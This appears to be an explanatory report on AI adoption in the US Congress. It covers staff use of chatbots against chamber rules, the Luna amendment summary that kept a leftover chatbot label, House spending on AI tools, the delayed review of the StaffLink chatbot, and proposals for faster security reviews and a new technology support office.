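In theory, a staffer who breaks the rules can lose access to AI tools, be suspended or fired, or face fines and prison. Nobody the Post asked knew of the House or Senate formally disciplining anyone, but the CAO's office would not comment on enforcement and the Senate Sergeant at Arms didn't respond, so some cases may have stayed private. Catching violations depends mostly on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves, and the foundation's template also relies on such reports.

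One Republican aide exported years of phone contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account. He had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including which pitches each had accepted and which exchanges had gone badly. Entering the phone numbers alone would violate the foundation's template. He told the Post that staff still weren't supposed to enter constituent data, but he didn't know all the other rules.

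His case suggests that Harris and Wilson were right about unapproved use but too hopeful about secure tools as the remedy. Such tools give careful staff a safer choice, but they don't stop anyone from opening a personal account. Staff may be heeding the ban on constituent data more than the other rules. A Senate committee staffer who uses ChatGPT to turn raw data into tables, cutting a 15-minute job to 30 seconds, told the Washington Examiner, "I never give it anything sensitive."

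Other staff are stricter than the template requires. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields, estimates that AI saves her three or four hours a week. She uses Claude to find local reporters' contact details but won't use it to write to them or produce anything in her boss's name. The template would allow her to use it for first drafts of newsletters.

These interviews show that the chambers aren't visibly enforcing their rules, but not how common each habit is among thousands of staffers. Nor do they show that the rules are unenforceable. An employer can inspect accounts it pays for, though it has much less control over a chatbot on someone's own phone.

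### The Luna amendment and Senator Slotkin's spot checks

On June 24, 2026, the House Rules Committee's website carried a summary of an amendment by Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, to the annual defense bill. The summary had a timestamp and the words "Claude responded" in the middle, because a staffer had pasted in part of a chatbot conversation without removing the label. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* records the episode.

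Accounts differ on how much Claude wrote. A social media post that spread a screenshot said Luna had used Claude to draft the amendment, while Raw Story's *Backlash as GOP lawmaker doubles down on using AI on bills* (2026) said it had drafted the summary. According to The New Republic, Luna replied that her staff had used AI only to check the summary's spelling and grammar, and that she had told them to be more thorough. The leftover label could have come from either drafting or proofreading the summary, and it is not evidence that Claude wrote the amendment.

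Luna also wrote that most staff use AI, and the Post found that her office had broken no House rule. The foundation's template lists editing for clarity as a recommended use. The mistake was skipping the final human edit, which would have taken less than a minute. If the staffer entered the summary before the amendment was public, that probably also broke the template's ban on entering unpublished draft legislation.

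The office was caught only because the error was obvious. A false but well-written sentence in the same summary could have gone unnoticed, and neither the template nor the House rules would have made readers aware that AI was involved.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has tried to make her staff's checking more reliable. Her office's policy lets staff use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches. They can't upload personal information about constituents or the senator. These rules are close to the template, but Slotkin also requires AI training and unannounced spot checks. She told the Post that she didn't want to ban new tools, but "didn't want absolute schlock showing up in my memos".

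Spot checks give staff a reason to remember the rules, which a signed form alone may not. They will probably miss personal accounts, though, and a rule about "final products" is hard to enforce when a staffer has edited a chatbot's draft. The Post gave no results from the checks, so it is too early to judge them. Another office's experience suggests that written limits need some follow-up. A Republican press secretary there found her assistant using AI in violation of the office's policy and responded with what she called "a very robust conversation".

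### Spending records and AI detection

Spending records give a wider view than interviews. POPVOX's *Early signs of AI tool adoption in House of Representatives spending*, the scan that found the jump in early 2026, identified about $157,000 of spending on AI tools over the five quarters to March 2026. About 72% of that went to ChatGPT. Otter.ai, a transcription service, came second with almost $20,000, ahead of Claude with about $13,000. Members' offices accounted for roughly two-thirds of the total. Luna told the Post that she prefers Grok, but the records show only one entry for it, for $300.

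These sums are small for an institution of this size. They leave out free accounts and anything staff pay for themselves, and Copilot and Gemini don't appear by name. The scan found no AI tools in the Senate's records, which are harder to search because the Senate publishes them as PDFs. The records are therefore better evidence of growth in House offices' AI subscriptions than of how many staffers use AI.

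For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of all bills from the previous and current Congresses through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram classified about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, compared with 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written tributes and commentary that members add to the Record without delivering them. Including speeches with some AI assistance almost doubled the apparent use.

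This pattern is plausible, because a tribute to a retiring fire chief is easy to generate and carries little risk. The exact percentages are less certain. Pangram gave Decker much of the detection for free, and his post relies on the company's reputation for avoiding false positives, which a commenter questioned. A detector also can't show whether a person checked the text or whether staff used AI for research and summaries. After finding an error in his method, Decker withdrew one result, that staffers carry their AI habits from office to office, but the post's introduction still includes that result.

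He found no sign that AI had changed the policy content of bills or increased the number that members introduced. In a comment on the post, POPVOX Foundation praised the work but objected to counting bills as a measure of productivity, since AI could instead be affecting oversight, casework or the quality of legislation. The objection is fair, but the foundation offered no measurements of them either.

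## The StaffLink chatbot and the proposal for a congressional technology office

In early 2025, POPVOX Foundation asked the House to approve a chatbot the foundation had built. Ten months later, the House had not answered. Wilson used the case to argue for a different way of reviewing technology, and in 2026 she asked for money to speed up reviews and to create an office that would help staff use AI.

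### Four ways to obtain AI

In their January 2024 report, Harris and Wilson describe four ways a legislature can get AI. The easiest is to use the AI features in office software such as Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. These need no development and often no new purchase, but they suit scheduling and general drafting better than legislative work. Their data protections depend on the legislature's existing contract.

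A legislature can also let staff use commercial chatbots. Subscriptions cost little, but companies could then train on what staff typed, so Harris and Wilson wanted staff to enter only public, non-sensitive information. The enterprise versions the Senate approved in 2026 have loosened that limit.

A custom tool takes more work. The legislature builds its own interface and connects it to a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. GAO built Project Galileo this way. According to Harris and Wilson, AI companies' terms at the time barred them from keeping or training on data sent through an API. The legislature also needs skilled technical staff, well-organized records and money for maintenance. In her December 2025 testimony, Wilson gave two examples from abroad: Estonia's parliament has two legislative search assistants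 that run on OpenAI's API, and the European Parliament uses Anthropic's Claude to search more than two million documents.

Custom tools of this kind often use retrieval-augmented generation. If an intern asks whether she can accept a free lunch from a lobbyist, the software first searches the institution's documents and finds, say, three paragraphs on gifts in an ethics guide. It sends those paragraphs to the model with her question and an instruction to answer from them. The model is less likely to make up a rule when the prompt includes the relevant one. It can still give a wrong answer if the search picks the wrong paragraphs or the guide is out of date.

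The most expensive option is for a legislature to run its own model, trained on its bills, precedents and testimony. This would give it the most control, but Harris and Wilson thought the data, computing power and expertise would cost too much for now. They expected this option to become more practical as free, open models improved.

By March 2026 Wilson was warning House appropriators that custom models bought through multi-year contracts would be "woefully outdated" on delivery. She also supports custom tools, which she discussed on the podcast *Highway to Hill*. The two positions are consistent because a legislature that keeps its documents separate from the model can replace the model when a better one comes out.

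### What happened to StaffLink

StaffLink is a small custom chatbot for new congressional staff and interns. It answers questions about office protocols, constituent services and the traditions of Capitol Hill. It draws on guides for junior jobs such as scheduler and press assistant, along with material on housing, ethics and salary negotiation. POPVOX Foundation developed it with the company POPVOX and made it open source. Anyone can use the website, including students and constituents.

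The tool retrieves passages from these guides and sends them to an OpenAI model with its "creativity" setting turned down. A low setting makes the model's wording more predictable, but it doesn't stop the model from misreading a passage. The foundation's website therefore overstates the setting's effect when it claims that it makes the model pull only from the documents and that the method "ensures accurate answers". A wrong answer about gifts or outside income could get a new staffer into trouble, though a mistake about where to live would do little harm.

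The foundation submitted StaffLink for House approval in February 2025 through a congressional sponsor, whom Wilson did not name. On December 17 she told a House subcommittee that the House had neither approved nor denied it. Members who had submitted other tools told the foundation about similar delays. Wilson argued that a one-year review doesn't fit a two-year election cycle. A representative who took office in January 2025 and requested a tool that February would get approval with less than a year of the term left, after many interns had come and gone.

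No decision on StaffLink has become public since. The Civic Tech Field Guide listed the tool as active and experimental in March 2026. Wilson's list of the House's approved AI tools, written for AEI in June, did not include it.

The case shows that a sponsor can wait ten months without an answer, but it doesn't show why. An outsider couldn't tell whether the cause was a backlog, a flaw in the tool or a lost form. That is a reason to tell applicants where their request stands and why, whatever the merits of StaffLink.

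### What the security review protects

Ken Ward, who runs the CAO's House Digital Service, gave the CAO's side of the argument at the same hearing. The House reviews any cloud service that it did not build, own or contract for. Reviewers assess each product's suitability for its purpose, security risks, technical specifications and legal terms. By December 2025 House offices could choose from more than 90 approved applications.

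Ward wrote that the rules are strict because of past problems with vendors. Over two decades, some vendors had financial trouble that disrupted service to members' offices, and several had repeated security failures that put constituents' data at risk. One member's office permanently lost all its constituent records because of a vendor's technical limitations.

These examples support a slow review for software that stores casework. They are less relevant to StaffLink, which doesn't need constituent data, but StaffLink could still cause problems. An intern might paste in a constituent's letter and ask how to answer it, which would send the letter to the foundation's software and then to OpenAI. An attacker who took over the site could use it to mislead House staff. The foundation might also stop maintaining StaffLink.

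A hurried reviewer could miss problems like these, and staff would probably trust an approved tool more than an unapproved one. Attackers also target the House. In the first half of 2026, its security team dealt with five major incidents and 163 other notable events, according to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026).

Ward agreed with part of Wilson's complaint. He wrote that new companies offering AI software for constituent mail and casework had "no easy path to sell to the House". A few existing vendors hold all the data in their own systems, so newcomers can't get it without going through them. He proposed a "data lake", a store that the House would control and that each member could open to chosen tools. An office would still have its records if a vendor failed, so trying a new company would be less risky. The data lake would take several years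 to build, and the CAO now has money from a House modernization account to start work on it.

### Faster reviews and a new CAO

In her December testimony, Wilson asked the CAO to publish its requirements and proposed a quicker cybersecurity review, authority to run small pilots of low-risk tools, and test environments where offices could try a product before the whole House adopted it. She also wanted shorter contracts and a clear way for members to suggest tools.

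Stephanie Bice, who chairs the subcommittee, asked the witnesses whether the House could speed up approvals and whether rejected vendors could learn why. Ward promised more information for vendors and staff in the new year, according to the transcript in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). He said the CAO was also working with committee staff on the cloud review policy. He did not say whether rejected vendors are told why.

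Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, suggested starting with a tool that doesn't connect to House systems, such as one that sorts public comments for a hearing. The House could try that almost immediately. Wilson said that legislatures abroad had moved faster by sorting tools into risk tiers.

In March 2026 Wilson asked for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and create a fast track for low-risk submissions, such as minor updates to approved products and tools with a good security record in similar government settings. Tools that handle sensitive data would still get a full review. She said that every submission at the time went through the same assessment, that waits of more than a year were not uncommon, and that some applicants never got a formal response.

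The principle is sound, but judging by the CAO's figures, the fast track might cover few products. Of the cloud and AI products approved in the first half of 2026, reviewers had rated 90% as moderate risk and 1% as high risk, leaving at most 9% as low risk. These figures exclude products that the House rejected or was still reviewing, and they may not count minor updates. If the ratings stay as they are, hiring more reviewers would probably shorten more waits than the fast track.

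The CAO has acted on some of this. By the end of June 2026, it was developing a secure environment where House offices could experiment with advanced uses of AI. Its AI Center had supported recommendations for 15 AI services, and another team had processed 26 requests for new cloud products. The report gives no waiting times, so it doesn't show whether reviews have become faster.

Wilson also urged House leaders to choose a CAO who "prioritizes innovation". Catherine Szpindor, the CAO, was leaving at the end of 2025, and Roll Call's *Catherine Szpindor to step down as House CAO at end of year* (2025) reported that her deputy would fill in. The deputy, Anne Dressendorfer Binsted, became acting CAO on December 31, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chief Administrative Officers of the House*. She still held that role when her office published its report in August 2026. The House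 elects a CAO at the start of each Congress, so the next regular vote is in January 2027.

Binsted's office released a secure chatbot to all House staff in June and plans more AI projects, so her first six months don't look hostile to AI. But some of this work began under Szpindor, and an acting officer may be reluctant to rewrite the review process for a successor.

### The C-TECH proposal

Wilson also asked appropriators for $1 million to set up the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH, because faster approval would not teach anyone to use the tools. The office would train staff, hold office hours, contact offices that hadn't asked for help, and write practical guides for members' offices and committees. Despite its name, it would be a House office and would not serve the Senate.

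Wilson modeled C-TECH on the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, another small, independent and nonpartisan office that the House created to meet a need no existing office did. She also compared it to CRS, GAO and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress set up when it lacked expertise. The ombuds office is the closer comparison, because those agencies are far larger and produce their own research.

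The first phase would have six staff, which works out to about $167,000 per person for salary, benefits and all other office expenses. The House has 441 members, including nonvoting ones, so each C-TECH employee would be responsible for about 74 offices, not counting committees. The staff could visit every office once a year but couldn't coach each one regularly.

Another $650,000 would pay for experiments at eight support offices. CBO would get $250,000, CRS $100,000, and the other six, including the House's drafting lawyers, $50,000 each. Each office would compare at least two AI platforms over a year, and the people who do the work, rather than technical staff, would lead the tests. GAO would get nothing because it already has an innovation lab. This seems a sensible way to avoid a large purchase that nobody uses, though $50,000 won't buy much staff time for careful testing.

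The three requests, including the $500,000 for reviews, totaled $2.15 million. There is no confirmation that appropriators granted any of them. In June, Wilson still described the foundation as helping to fill the training gap.

One objection to C-TECH is that the House already has people who could do the job. In the first half of 2026, the CAO's AI Center developed training for district, communications, legislative and administrative staff. It also taught a class on AI and legislative writing, met with whole offices and reviewed their AI policies. This work covers most of what C-TECH would do. The CAO's coaches, who advise staff on their jobs, held 816 one-on-one consultations in the same period and could cover AI in them. Even the whistleblower office gets help with its training modules from the CAO's staff academy.

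Wilson answered that the AI Center had no dedicated staff or money. If that is still true, funding it might be cheaper than creating another office. But a staffer who has already put something sensitive into a chatbot may find it easier to ask an independent office for help than to ask people who work for the House's cybersecurity department.

CRS seems less suited to the role. It serves both chambers and knows legislative research well, but its own trial of AI summaries went badly. Its director testified in June 2026 about the agency's present and future use of AI. According to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, that hearing centered on whether and how AI could help CRS serve Congress in line with the agency's own standards. Coaching hundreds of offices on Copilot would be a different job from using AI in CRS's own work.

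The $1 million cost is harder to judge. It is small for the House, but more than six times what House records show offices spending on AI tools other than Copilot in the five quarters to March 2026. On the other hand, about half of the House's Copilot licenses were still unused in August 2026. If that is because staff don't know how to use Copilot, training could be worth more than buying another product, but it won't help much if they prefer ChatGPT.

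### The foundation's interests

The foundation also asked for changes that could benefit its own chatbot. Wilson was open about this, using StaffLink as the main example in her argument for faster reviews. StaffLink is free, so approval would bring the foundation attention and credibility rather than sales. It might not qualify for the fast track she described, because it is neither an update to an approved product nor a tool with a long security record in government. C-TECH, meanwhile, would take over much of the training the foundation now provides.

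The foundation's connection to POPVOX, the company, is a better reason for questions. One of the founders explains in *Congress as First Branch, Once Again* that they started the nonprofit in 2021 to house advising, training and publishing that had become "massive mission creep" at the company. The two organizations share a mission and built StaffLink together. Anne Meeker, a former managing director of the foundation who wrote its casework guide, has returned to the company to work on AI products. The company says these will focus on state and local governments, so easier House purchasing rules might not help it much, but they could if it decided to sell AI tools to Congress.

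Philanthropy has supported work close to the company's business before. Democracy Fund, a grantmaker, describes a POPVOX LegiDash Fund under the Tides Foundation that was to develop a free dashboard where congressional staff could read and answer messages that POPVOX delivered to Congress. The dashboard would also have made the company's message service more useful.

Wilson told appropriators that staff trust the foundation because of its "philanthropically funded, vendor-neutral position." Some of its work is vendor-neutral. She shows staff several companies' models side by side, and her experimentation fund would require agencies to compare at least two platforms. StaffLink runs on OpenAI alone, but a small project has to choose a vendor.

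An organization funded by philanthropy is not necessarily neutral, because a donor can have a stake in an AI company. Wilson names no donor in either testimony. A list of the foundation's current funders, with amounts, would let appropriators judge the claim of neutrality.
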